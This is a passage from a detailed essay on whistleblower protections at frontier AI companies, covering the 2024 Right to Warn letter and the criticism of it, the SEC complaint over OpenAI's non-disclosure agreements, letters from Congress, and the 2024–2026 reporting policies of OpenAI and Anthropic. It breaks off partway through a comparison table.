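Later proposals are more specific about how to limit disclosure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers how inspectors might check that AI developers are obeying an international agreement, and suggests that employees could be allowed to reveal only a very small amount of information. The parties could also agree beforehand on what an inspector may ask. An employee might be free to say whether the company finished its tests before release, but not to describe them. This would protect secrets well, but it would not help an employee whose concern fell outside the agreed questions. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) addresses a more ordinary problem: staff may fear breaching their contracts when they talk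 to outside reviewers. It recommends that managers tell them exactly what they may share.

### Leaks and trust

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, addressed the signatories directly. He agreed that some form of whistleblower protection was necessary, but thought that disclosing a frontier developer's confidential information could be "outright dangerous", even with good intentions. He also thought the letter would in effect give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose things on their own judgement. He would have preferred a narrower request, limited to discussions of risk that involve no confidential material.

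"Carte blanche" overstates what the letter asked for, because the signatories accepted two limits, but Achiam had a point that the limits were loose. No company was known to have a channel that met the letter's standard, so nobody yet had to use one before going public. The signatories also never defined "risk-related", and their list of risks ranged from inequality to extinction.

His alternative would have defeated most of the letter's purpose, however, as Hilton's public explanation shows. Hilton used the example of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities in new models. He called it well drafted and thorough, but said that OpenAI was under great commercial pressure and that the teams applying the framework might have little recourse if they did not get enough time to do the work properly. An employee who noticed that the company had broken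 such a commitment could turn only to the company. There might be no anonymous channel for reporting conduct that was not criminal, and her confidentiality agreement would stop her from telling the public. A right to discuss only non-confidential matters would not let her mention the breach, because the breach would itself be confidential.

Hilton added that the contracts OpenAI staff signed on joining had once put their vested equity at risk if the company fired them for "cause", which in his account included breaching confidentiality. He gave OpenAI credit for retracting this, but said that employees could still fear dismissal or a lawsuit for damages. He described the group's request as protection for "responsibly disclosing" concerns about risk, which is much more modest than what Achiam was attacking and somewhat more modest than the letter's wording.

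Achiam also wrote that staff at AI companies had been able to talk in public about catastrophic risk for years, with their leaders' support, on the understanding that nobody would share confidential information. He argued that if safety researchers now reserved the right to share it, product teams would stop trusting them and stop inviting them to sensitive meetings.

Amanda Askell, who worked at Anthropic and had not signed the letter, replied that this didn't have to happen. She said colleagues had asked for her views on ethical concerns before launches, even though they knew she might delay or stop one, because they trusted her to be reasonable and did not want to launch with a serious problem. This answers only part of the objection, since a product manager could welcome concerns raised in a meeting and still dread someone publishing what people said there. Both Achiam and Askell argued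 only from personal experience. Confidential reports to a regulator would probably damage trust less than public disclosures, so Achiam's worry counts mainly against the demand about confidential information.

Mowshowitz came to a similar view. He thought the other three demands should be uncontroversial, but that this one went too far, because no promise not to retaliate would be credible and the threat of leaks would do a lot of damage. If things were bad enough, he thought, an employee should break the rules and take the consequences. But he distinguished between firing someone, taking her equity and suing her, and thought it "highly reasonable" to ask that companies at least not sue or blacklist people for sounding the alarm. That is arguably a better demand than the one in the letter, because a company can hardly keep sharing secrets with someone who publishes them, but has no similar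 need to sue or blacklist her.

### A letter without a scandal

Other critics complained that the signatories had not revealed anything. In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Casey Newton noted that Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint in the *Times*, about a 2022 test of Microsoft's Bing search engine in India. Some OpenAI employees believed that the test version contained GPT-4, which had not yet been released, and Kokotajlo said he had heard that Microsoft ran the test without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. A Microsoft spokesperson denied to Roose that the test had used any OpenAI model. Newton also found that AI safety researchers' hypotheses could not yet be tested and that the letter gave little idea of what safe development would look like. But he accepted that the contracts might explain the lack of detail, and he thought employees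 should be able to talk about the risks they were seeing.

Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, was less sympathetic. In *The Open Letter*, he called it "baffling" that people worried about bias, misinformation and loss of control would write about non-disclosure agreements instead. He argued that they should speak out now and accept the consequences, since they were clever people who could always write books.

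This is a bit unfair to Kokotajlo, who had already refused to sign the exit agreement even though he expected to lose his equity. An employee who reveals confidential information also risks a lawsuit. More importantly, the signatories were asking for a right to warn, which is useful to have before there is anything to warn about. Nanda, for example, signed although he had nothing to report. The letter is therefore not evidence that OpenAI was hiding a terrible discovery.

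The signatories responded to the charge that they were preoccupied with far-off catastrophes by saying that their concerns were broader. Roose and the Associated Press noted that some of them had ties to effective altruism, a movement that puts great weight on preventing AI disasters, and Kokotajlo put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 per cent. Ziegler told the Associated Press that the group also cared about fairness, misuse, lost jobs and manipulation. Hilton hoped for support from researchers who study the fairness of today's systems as well as from those who worry about catastrophe. The breadth of these concerns probably made the letter easier to support, but it also made it even less clear which disclosures the letter would protect.

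### The companies' first responses

OpenAI did not accept or reject any of the four demands. Its spokeswoman Lindsey Held told Roose that the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep engaging with governments and civil society. She said employees already had ways to express their concerns, including the anonymous hotline. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), the company also cited its new Safety and Security Committee, led by board members and OpenAI's safety leaders.

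An internal hotline is a reasonable answer to a complaint that employees have nowhere to go, but a weaker one when the complaint is that they can go only to the company.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, gave a podcast interview around the same time that suggests why some staff might not have trusted internal channels. He said that after a major security incident he sent the board a memo about the company's poor protection against espionage, and that human resources gave him an official warning for it. He said that when OpenAI later fired him, it told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. The main official ground was that he had leaked information in a document he shared with outside researchers, though he said he had removed confidential material from it first. This is only his account. Mowshowitz, writing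 more than a week later, had seen no denial from OpenAI, though companies often refuse to discuss dismissals. If the account is accurate, an employee could get into serious trouble at OpenAI just for writing to its board, one of the three recipients the signatories had proposed.

A Google spokesman declined to comment to the *New York Times*, and Google DeepMind did not respond to TIME. Neither publication quoted a statement from Anthropic about the letter. Askell mentioned Anthropic's hotline with approval but was writing as an individual employee.

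## The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, July 2024

The Right to Warn signatories wanted AI companies to loosen their contracts voluntarily. In the same month, June 2024, one or more people from OpenAI complained to the SEC that the company's contracts were already illegal. The Washington Post made the complaint public on 13 July in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024).

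### A confidential complaint and a public letter

The whistleblowers submitted their formal complaint to the SEC in June, with copies of OpenAI's agreements attached. The complaint remains confidential. On 1 July their lawyer sent a seven-page letter to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, pressing him to investigate quickly. Congress received a copy, and the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, shared the letter with the newspaper and the Associated Press. ABC News published the AP's report as *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

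The lawyer was Stephen Kohn, whose Washington firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, specialises in whistleblower cases. The newspaper claimed to have only the letter, although the firm's press release, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), suggests that it had obtained the complaint itself. The public therefore knows about the complaint only from the letter and from the descriptions given by Kohn, who was an advocate for one side.

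Nobody has publicly identified Kohn's clients. Kohn (2024), in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, wrote only that he had filed for "one or more employees or former employees". There were probably at least two, since The Washington Post quoted a person it described as one of the whistleblowers, who said the contracts sent the message that OpenAI did not want its staff talking to federal regulators. It is also unclear whether any of them signed the Right to Warn letter. Lawrence Lessig, not Kohn, represented members of that group.

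More importantly, it is not known whether the complaint accuses OpenAI of anything besides writing bad contracts. Kohn said it asked the SEC to investigate both the agreements and "the underlying issues or misconduct" that the agreements might have deterred employees from reporting. His clients may have described specific misconduct, or only suggested that the SEC look for some. The letter to Gensler is almost entirely about the contracts.

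### What Rule 21F-17(a) forbids

The Dodd-Frank Act offers awards for original information about violations of federal securities law (SEC, 2011). The award programme would work badly if employers could make people sign away the right to take part.

Rule 21F-17(a) forbids anyone to "take any action to impede an individual" from contacting SEC staff directly about "a possible securities law violation". The eCFR's current text, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, makes an exception for certain agreements that protect a client's dealings with a lawyer. If an employee has contacted the SEC, the next paragraph of the rule lets SEC staff talk to her without first asking her company's lawyers.

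The ban covers "any action to impede", "including enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement". Since enforcement is only one example, the SEC holds that asking someone to sign an agreement can violate the ban. It also holds that a company can impede reporting without forbidding it, by making it less worthwhile to report.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), an order against the shoe retailer, applies both ideas. In return for severance pay, about 148 departing employees had signed agreements that let them report to the SEC but made them give up any award. The SEC found a violation even though it was unaware of any case in which Foot Locker had enforced this term or in which anyone had kept quiet because of it.

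The SEC can act against a confidentiality clause without first finding an employee who was deterred from reporting. Such employees are hard to find, because someone who reads her contract and decides not to contact the SEC is unlikely to tell the agency about it. If the SEC had to find one first, companies would face the least risk from the clauses that deterred employees most effectively.

The SEC's approach lets it punish wording that may have changed nobody's behaviour. Jay Dubow and Ghillaine Reid, two securities lawyers writing on LexBlog in 2026, say that all the enforcement actions over such wording have ended in settlements, so no court has decided whether it in fact impedes whistleblowers.

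They overlook one case that did reach judgment, although it does not answer their question. Collector's Coffee, a company that the SEC had accused of fraud, made investors promise not to contact government agencies to prompt an investigation. It then sued one investor who had talked to the SEC, and it told others about the lawsuit. In *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Collector's Coffee Inc. et al*, Judge Victor Marrero (2021) rejected the company's arguments that the SEC had no authority to make the rule and that the rule violated the First Amendment. He found that the company had broken the rule. Arnold & Porter's *In Case of First Impression, Federal Court Rules that Whistleblower Protections Extend* (2022) calls this the first federal ruling to apply the rule to outside investors. But Collector's Coffee had gone to court to enforce its clause, so Marrero did not need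 to decide whether an unenforced clause would also break the rule.

### The four allegations

In the letter, Kohn listed four kinds of unlawful term and cited earlier SEC orders for each. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) summarised him as saying that the agreements prohibited employees from communicating with the SEC about securities violations, which is a stronger claim than any on his list.

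The agreements attached to the complaint are not public, so the best available check on its claims is the exit agreement that Vox published in May. The check is imperfect because Kohn referred to contracts that people signed to get jobs and severance pay, and the published agreement offered no severance. His clients had therefore probably given the SEC other documents as well.

His first allegation was that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. If a former finance employee believed that OpenAI had exaggerated the quality of its safeguards to investors, reporting this would require her to tell a third party that her former bosses were dishonest, which the clause forbids. A court would probably refuse to enforce the clause against her, but she would risk losing her vested equity if it did not refuse.

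The published exit agreement only partly fits the allegation. Its non-disparagement clause covered statements to any third party, but another part allowed employees to give information to government agencies. A good lawyer would probably have told the departing employee that this permission overrode the clause, but she had only seven days to find one.

Kohn also alleged that OpenAI required employees to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. This would be the most damaging of the four terms, because an employee who asks for consent reveals that she plans to report the company. Her managers then have time to prepare a defence or find another reason to dismiss her, and she loses the anonymity that the SEC would have offered. A duty merely to notify the company would do nearly as much harm, because it would also expose her.

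The SEC's first case under the rule, in 2015, involved a consent requirement. The contractor KBR paid $130,000, according to *Rule 21F-17 Violations* by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the firm that represented the whistleblower. But the allegation that OpenAI required consent is hard to reconcile with the exit agreement that Vox published, which let people talk to government agencies. The evidence must be in another contract, perhaps one that employees signed when they joined, and outsiders can't assess it.

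The third kind of term required secrecy about unlawful agreements. OpenAI's exit agreement did require that its own terms be kept secret. An illegal contract is the main evidence of its illegality, so an employee who may not show it to anyone cannot easily report it. She also can't ask former colleagues whether they signed the same thing.

Kohn's precedent was a January 2024 case against J.P. Morgan Securities, the bank's brokerage and investment advice business. The SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024) explains that the firm regularly asked retail clients to sign a confidential release if it had paid them more than $1,000 to settle a dispute. The release let them answer questions from the SEC but not contact it on their own initiative. That permission was of little use, since the SEC can't ask about a problem nobody has reported to it.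 OpenAI's exit agreement was less restrictive because it did not make people wait for an agency to approach them.

Finally, Kohn alleged that employees had to waive the awards Congress set up for whistleblowers. This is the best documented of the four allegations because the waiver is in the exit agreement that Vox published.

Such a waiver can discourage reporting without prohibiting it. A whistleblower may lose her job and struggle to find another in an industry with few large employers. The possibility of an award makes that risk easier to accept, particularly for someone with a family to support, and the waiver removes that possibility. Kohn cited five SEC orders against companies that used similar terms, including the asset manager BlackRock and the insurer Health Net.

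OpenAI's waiver also closely resembles Foot Locker's. OpenAI's deal was worse for employees in one respect, because they signed to keep equity they had already earned, whereas Foot Locker paid severance for signing.

Kohn made further legal claims, which look weaker. He told The Washington Post that the agreements threatened employees with criminal prosecution under trade secret law if they reported violations to federal authorities. *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (Luskin, 2024) lists trade secret law among the laws that OpenAI had potentially violated. Luskin worked for Kohn's firm, so this is the firm's own position. But an employer that omits the notice of immunity that trade secret law requires mainly loses some of what it could otherwise recover in court.

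Kohn also suggested that the agreements might violate obstruction of justice laws. The provision he cited to Gensler makes it a crime to harm someone in retaliation for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. A contract that someone signs before reporting anything is not retaliation for a report, so it is hard to see how the provision applies unless the confidential complaint describes a reprisal.

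### What the whistleblowers wanted the SEC to do

Kohn made four requests in the letter. He wanted the SEC to:

- make OpenAI hand over every employment, severance and investor agreement that contained a non-disclosure clause
- make it tell all current and past employees about the violations, and about their right to report to the SEC confidentially and anonymously
- fine it for each improper agreement
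- direct it to "cure" the chilling effect of its past practices.

OpenAI had begun to change its exit papers by then. Kohn argued that the SEC should act regardless, because it had penalised KBR even though KBR had agreed to correct its wording and contact the people who had signed.

The fines would probably have been small. Judging by three of its settlements, the SEC does not seem to fine companies a fixed amount per agreement. The number of agreements at Monolith Resources, an energy and technology company, comes from the law firm Willkie.

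| Company and year | What the agreements did | People who signed | Penalty | Penalty per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolith Resources, 2023 | Waived awards | 22 | $225,000 | About $10,200 |
| J.P. Morgan Securities, 2024 | Stopped clients from approaching the SEC | Hundreds | $18 million | More than $18,000, if fewer than 1,000 signed |
| Foot Locker, 2026 | Waived awards | About 148 | $148,000 | About $1,000 |

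The number of people who signed OpenAI's agreements is not publicly known. If 1,000 people signed, the fine would be $1 million at the Foot Locker rate and about $10 million at the Monolith rate. Even the larger fine would be about 0.01% of OpenAI's $86 billion valuation.

A fine of that size would not deter a company seriously worried about leaks. Chris Baker, a San Francisco lawyer who won a $27 million settlement for Google employees over confidentiality agreements, told The Washington Post that employers had learned that leaks sometimes cost far more than litigation, so they were willing to take the risk.

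The request to notify employees might have achieved more. Press accounts of OpenAI's message to former employees on 23 May do not mention the award waiver. A former employee could have learned from OpenAI that she was free to criticise it on social media without learning that she could claim an award from the SEC. Monolith had faced the same problem. When the SEC (2023) set Monolith's penalty, it took into account that the company had told former employees their agreements did not limit their right to awards.

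Luskin gives a longer list of the firm's demands, including awards for whistleblowers who report illegal NDAs. Kohn's clients could therefore have profited from a successful case, as Congress intended when it designed the award programme. Their financial interest does not change the wording of the contracts, but it is a reason to rely more on the published agreements than on the lawyers' account of them.

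### Whether the rule covers a private company

The fact that OpenAI's shares did not trade on an exchange is a poor defence for the company, although people often think of the SEC as the regulator of companies whose shares do.

The rule applies to any "person" and does not mention a stock-market listing. In September 2023 the SEC applied it to Monolith, a privately held company. Monolith's agreements let former employees take part in government investigations, but a term quoted by JD Supra denied them "the right to recover money damages" or other relief awarded by an agency. Jason Burt, who ran the SEC office that investigated the company, said that "both private and public companies" had to understand that they could not use such agreements.

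NYU's *SEC Takes First Rule 21F-17(a) Action Against Private Company* specifies that Monolith was the first privately held company, other than brokers and investment advisers, to be charged under the rule. The SEC supervises brokers and advisers closely whether or not they are listed, so the Monolith case is much stronger evidence than earlier cases against them that the rule could be enforced against a company like OpenAI. Arnold & Porter's *SEC Sweeps Up More Companies Over Whistleblower-Impeding Language* (2023) describes the Monolith case as part of an apparent sweep, along with a case against the property firm CBRE in the same month.

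It makes sense for the rule to cover private companies, because they also sell securities and can lie to the buyers. At OpenAI, the people at risk included outside investors as well as employees, who held much of their pay as equity and had to decide whether to sell it in a tender offer. If OpenAI misled either group, an employee who knew about it would have had information to report to the SEC.

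Some doubt remains because Monolith settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no judge examined the SEC's authority over it. Bishop, in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?*, observes that the rule could seemingly apply to anyone, but a court might hesitate to read it so literally. OpenAI would be a bad test case for narrowing the rule, because it had investors, had issued equity to its staff, and arranged sales of that equity.

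### Whether it protects a warning about safety

The rule protects only communication with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. Kohn's letter, however, repeatedly refers to the dangers of AI, and The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had allegedly stopped staff from warning regulators about grave risks to humanity.

This did not weaken the case against the contracts, because a clause that obstructs reports of every kind also obstructs reports of securities fraud. The SEC does not have to show that any employee had a fraud to report. It accused Foot Locker only of using such a clause. Pillsbury, another law firm, found the Foot Locker case notable because the SEC brought it without any apparent fraud or harm to investors.

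The limit matters more to an employee who wants to use the rule. Even if the SEC had accepted all of Kohn's allegations and fined OpenAI for every agreement, the rule would not have protected a researcher who warned the SEC or a federal biosecurity office only that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon.

An employee has to connect her concern to investors to bring it within the rule. The day before it reported on the complaint, *The Washington Post* published claims that OpenAI had rushed testing of its latest model to meet a May launch date, and that staff thought the company had failed to follow its own testing protocol. OpenAI denied cutting corners. If the claims were true and OpenAI had assured investors that it always followed the protocol, an employee who knew both facts could reasonably report that the company had misled its investors on a matter they cared about.

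The word "possible" means that she does not have to prove a violation or even be sure that there is one. She may not know what the company told investors, but the SEC could find out. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee, also filed complaints with the SEC, but Facebook was a listed company with a long record of public statements to shareholders. A private company publishes much less, so its staff have less to compare with what they see at work.

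Luskin reports that Kohn considers an anonymous complaint to the SEC or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission the safest way to raise a safety concern about AI. That is probably good advice for an employee with evidence of fraud, but if her evidence concerns only safety, the complaint may keep her name secret and still go to an agency that has no power to act on it.

Kohn tried to close the gap by invoking President Biden's executive order on AI, which told federal agencies to enforce existing laws against the technology's harms. But telling agencies to enforce a law does not change what the law covers, and a safety risk does not become securities fraud because the SEC treats it as urgent.

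The complaint could still have helped safety researchers indirectly. A company that has to rewrite its contracts to permit reports to the SEC may find it simplest to permit reports to every agency. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (October 2024) does roughly this, permitting reports to the SEC, two other named agencies, and other government bodies. This removes a contractual obstacle to safety reports but does not give someone a legal remedy if the company dismisses them for making one.

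### OpenAI's reply

In response to the allegations, OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told The Washington Post that the company's whistleblower policy "protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures". She added that OpenAI considered debate about the technology essential and had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. OpenAI did not address each allegation individually.

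This answers the first allegation, at least for people who left after the change. It does not address the waiver of awards, the allegation with the strongest public evidence. Wong also spoke of a policy that protects employees, while much of the complaint was about contracts that former employees had signed. A policy that allows something a contract forbids may be a good defence if the company sues, but it is less reassuring to someone deciding whether to call the SEC, especially a former employee who has never seen the policy.

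OpenAI may not have seen the complaint when it responded, and companies facing a possible investigation rarely discuss the details with reporters. Grassley said that the agreements appeared to have a "chilling effect", and he wrote to the company on 1 August.

### No public outcome, and enforcement since 2025

Kohn said in July 2024 that the SEC had responded to the complaint. He did not say whether it had opened an investigation or only acknowledged receiving the complaint. The Washington Post could not establish whether there was an investigation, and the SEC did not answer the newspaper's request for comment. As of early October 2026, no public outcome has emerged.

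The SEC's silence is weak evidence about the complaint's merits. The agency generally investigates in private and can close a case without telling the public. It may have decided that OpenAI's reforms were enough, concluded that the law didn't support a case, or never seriously investigated. It may also still be investigating.

The SEC's priorities have changed since Kohn wrote to Gensler. Dubow and Reid note on LexBlog that the agency brought a steady stream of cases under the rule during Gensler's tenure, and they identify the Foot Locker order of May 2026 as the first under his successor, Paul Atkins. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes Atkins's general approach to enforcement as "quality over quantity" and reports that the enforcement division had changed directors twice in less than a year.

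Lawyers differ slightly on what the Foot Locker order means. Dubow and Reid expect the SEC to keep bringing cases over contract language. Ervine (2026), in *SEC Enforcement*, quotes the law firm Debevoise's more cautious view that the current Commission "may be less active" on this rule but will still pursue wording that its staff consider clearly unlawful. Debevoise's view fits the small number of cases better.

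Even on that reading, the SEC still penalises wording like OpenAI's award waiver. Foot Locker had begun to phase out its waiver before the SEC contacted it, but overlooked some templates until June 2024. It paid a penalty for a term very similar to one that OpenAI was using that spring. The order came almost two years after Foot Locker stopped using the waiver, so a long wait does not by itself mean that the SEC has dropped a case. But by October 2026 the complaint against OpenAI was more than two years old, and a settlement over contracts whose text is already public should not need a long investigation.

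## How OpenAI and other developers changed their policies, 2024 to 2026

While the SEC kept silent, members of Congress wrote to OpenAI three times in the summer of 2024 to ask what it had changed. OpenAI answered some of their questions, published a whistleblowing policy that October, and rewrote it in January 2026. By then Anthropic had published part of its own policy, but Google DeepMind had not published one.

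### Three letters from Congress

Five senators, four Democrats and an independent, wrote to Sam Altman on 22 July. In the letter, which Senator Schatz's office (2024) released, they asked him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce its permanent non-disparagement agreements. They also wanted OpenAI to remove any other term that could punish public criticism, for example by excluding critics from tender offers. OpenAI's code of conduct already required its suppliers to ban retaliation and give whistleblowers a reporting channel, so the senators asked whether OpenAI followed these practices itself.

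Jason Kwon replied to the senators on 31 July. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), he pledged not to enforce the non-disparagement agreements, except where they were mutual. The senators had also asked about OpenAI's power to stop people selling equity in tender offers. Kwon left that power in place and wrote instead that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so, whatever agreements people had signed.

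Kwon also described an anonymous reporting service, the Integrity Line, which he said OpenAI had introduced in March 2024, though the company's website gives the date as April. Either way, the line opened before Vox published its first report in May, so it wasn't a response to the scandal.

After his staff had asked OpenAI for records twice in July, Grassley (2024) sent three questions of his own on 1 August. He asked for copies of any revised agreements and a list of SEC investigations into the company since 2023. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. The answer would have helped test Stephen Kohn's allegation that staff needed the company's consent, because any such request would have suggested that at least some employees thought they did.

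OpenAI responded publicly that day, and Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) quotes its statements. Spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company had "voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees back in May". Altman wrote on X that it had also voided the provisions allowing it to cancel vested equity. Both statements went further than OpenAI's notice of 23 May, which promised only not to enforce the terms. Bourgeois also left out the exception Kwon had made the day before for mutual agreements.

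OpenAI had updated its documents in July, which may have closed the gap. But Grassley's spokeswoman said the company had not handed over the agreements he had asked for, and no written reply to his three questions has become public, though OpenAI may have replied privately. In a June 2025 press release from his office, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley was still complaining about the chilling effect of AI companies' "alleged use" of restrictive agreements. He was promoting a bill at the time, so this is only weak evidence that OpenAI had failed to satisfy him.

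The most searching letter came on 8 August from two Massachusetts Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan. Warren and Trahan (2024) asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had penalised anyone for using it. They also asked whether the Employee Handbook or an employee's contract would prevail if the two conflicted. The question mattered because OpenAI's spokespeople had repeatedly answered complaints about contracts by pointing to a policy. No reply to this letter has become public either.

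Warren and Trahan also discussed Microsoft's 2022 test of Bing in India, the one specific incident that Daniel Kokotajlo had raised in the *New York Times*. Microsoft had originally denied his claim, but they wrote that the company had since admitted using an early version of GPT-4 there before the safety board approved it.

### The policy of October 2024

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its policy for raising concerns, the three-page Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2024). It was still the only one in July 2025, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI, 2025), which began a campaign that month to persuade the others to publish theirs. Pressure from Congress may have prompted OpenAI to publish, though no public evidence proves it.

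In this first version, OpenAI promised a "fair, accurate, and timely" investigation of alleged misconduct, meaning breaches of the law or of company policy. It would refer complaints about business decisions, expressly including product launches, to the teams responsible for the subject. If a tester complained that OpenAI was about to release a dangerous model, but the release broke no law or company policy, the complaint might therefore have gone to the people running the release.

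Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticises the policy for routing reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend OpenAI against the person reporting. It adds that most OpenAI staff work at will, so the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason, and that they could lose lucrative future payouts.

### The rewritten policy of January 2026

On 12 January 2026 OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a thirteen-page one (OpenAI, 2026), which was still on its website in July. The biggest change is a new category, the "AI Safety Concern", which covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. OpenAI therefore promises not to punish a researcher who warns about a dangerous model whose release is legal, a warning that section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code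 does not cover.

The new text may be narrower in one respect. In 2024 OpenAI's examples of misconduct included any violation of its policies on safe development. The 2026 examples limit this to "intentional violations", and OpenAI now lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern. Its general definition of misconduct still covers breaches of company policy, so the boundary between misconduct and safety concerns is unclear. The distinction matters because OpenAI investigates misconduct but only reviews safety concerns, and an employee who discovers that a required test never took place will rarely know whether someone skipped it on purpose.

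The policy applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI. Former employees appear only in an appendix on the European Union, where whistleblower law covers them.

OpenAI would like people to discuss safety concerns in the normal course of work. They can also go to its Compliance team at any time, or report anonymously through the Integrity Line, which Compliance runs. This partly addresses the complaint about the legal team.

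Staff are also "always free to report concerns to an outside authority", without telling OpenAI first. If their contracts match this, employees no longer need the consent that Kohn alleged OpenAI had required. The 2024 version covered agencies that enforce laws. The new one adds Congress and refers staff to the California Attorney General's hotline for reports of "potentially catastrophic safety issues". A government laboratory that tests AI models but enforces no law might still fall outside the definition. The clause doesn't mention SEC awards, although the waiver of awards was Kohn's best-documented allegation.

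OpenAI defines retaliation as any adverse action against someone for using their rights under the policy, from attempted dismissal to deliberate isolation. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Its examples don't include lawsuits or loss of equity, but "any adverse action" is broad enough to cover both. Someone who retaliates can lose their job, but the policy doesn't promise the victim reinstatement or compensation. If an employee's performance reviews get worse after they complain, they have to persuade OpenAI itself that the reviews weren't honest feedback.

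OpenAI says that it shares the names of people who report concerns only with those who need to know them, and that it can't use the metadata of an anonymous report to identify its author. In 2024 it also forbade staff to try to identify anyone who reported anonymously, but the general text of the new version omits that ban. A promise not to reveal a name without the person's explicit consent appears only in the EU appendix.

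OpenAI is much stricter about its own secrets. Its list of misconduct includes "media leaks" and taking documents outside its computer systems "unless protected by law". On the page introducing the policy, OpenAI (2026) says that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in protected disclosures, and cites the technology's importance for national security.

Employees in the EU may have more freedom to go to the press. According to OpenAI's summary of European law, it may protect an employee who does so after she has reported a concern and nobody has taken appropriate action within the legal time limit. It may also protect her if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger or that an official report would expose her to retaliation. The Right to Warn signatories wanted similar protection for people whose other options had failed, but they didn't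 specify a deadline. The protections in the appendix apply to reports about possible breaches of EU law, however, so a researcher in Europe who reported a dangerous but lawful model might be no better protected than a colleague in San Francisco.

### What happens to a report

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and to give an update within 30. Investigators from Compliance, Employee Relations or one of the security teams establish the facts, then agree on the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager". They may notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious.

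When someone raises a safety concern, Compliance and people who know the subject consider whether the right decision-makers have made, or are making, the decision with enough information. They can close the matter if they conclude that this is so, or pass it to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI writes that this review is not "a formal investigation" and sets no deadline for it.

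If the bioweapon tester reports her results and Compliance finds that the executives who approved the release had read them, the review has served its purpose, even if she is right about the danger and they are wrong. A company cannot reasonably let every engineer who disagrees stop a launch. But the Right to Warn signatories wanted a way to raise such concerns with an independent organisation, and the policy does not provide one.

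AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer has published. AIWI had sent the company thirteen recommendations on the 2024 text, and it found that the new version addressed eight of them at least in part, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that the revision had begun before the recommendations arrived, so they were not the only reason for the changes. AIWI praised the new deadlines, though these appear only in the part of the policy on misconduct. It also found no way to appeal an outcome, and could not tell how independent Compliance is of the lawyers and executives.

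Outsiders can check little beyond the policy's wording. OpenAI does not publish how many reports it receives, how many reach the board, or what happens to the people who make them. Warren and Trahan asked for this information in 2024.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The news site The Information reports that one company, which it does not name, responded to AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

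Anthropic was more receptive. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), a comparison of AI companies, recorded that Anthropic had no public policy but planned to share more soon. The next month Anthropic published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls it partial because Anthropic handles other kinds of misconduct under policies it has not released. An employee worried about a danger outside the Responsible Scaling Policy can't learn from the published text how Anthropic would treat her. Anthropic also writes the Responsible Scaling Policy itself, so revising it changes what people can report.

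Anthropic's staff can report anonymously through software from an outside supplier. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they concern the officer's own conduct. Both are founders of the company, so the process lacks the independent scrutiny that the Right to Warn signatories had in mind. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has promised to check compliance with its policy through monitoring and "both internal and external reviews", though AIWI did not yet know what these would measure.

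AIWI says Anthropic was the first developer to publish its whistleblowing policy without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. The claim about regulators is doubtful because in September 2025 California had enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting process.

Google DeepMind had still not published its policy in late January 2026, though this doesn't show that the policy is bad. Because Alphabet is a listed company, its staff can sell their vested shares freely and are protected by Sarbanes-Oxley. Neel Nanda, who signed the Right to Warn letter by name, still works at Google DeepMind and, as AIWI reports, runs the team studying the inner workings of AI models. This is mildly encouraging but not much of a test, because he had nothing to warn about.

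The table compares the three companies with the letter's four demands, on the evidence public by early 2026.

| Demand | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
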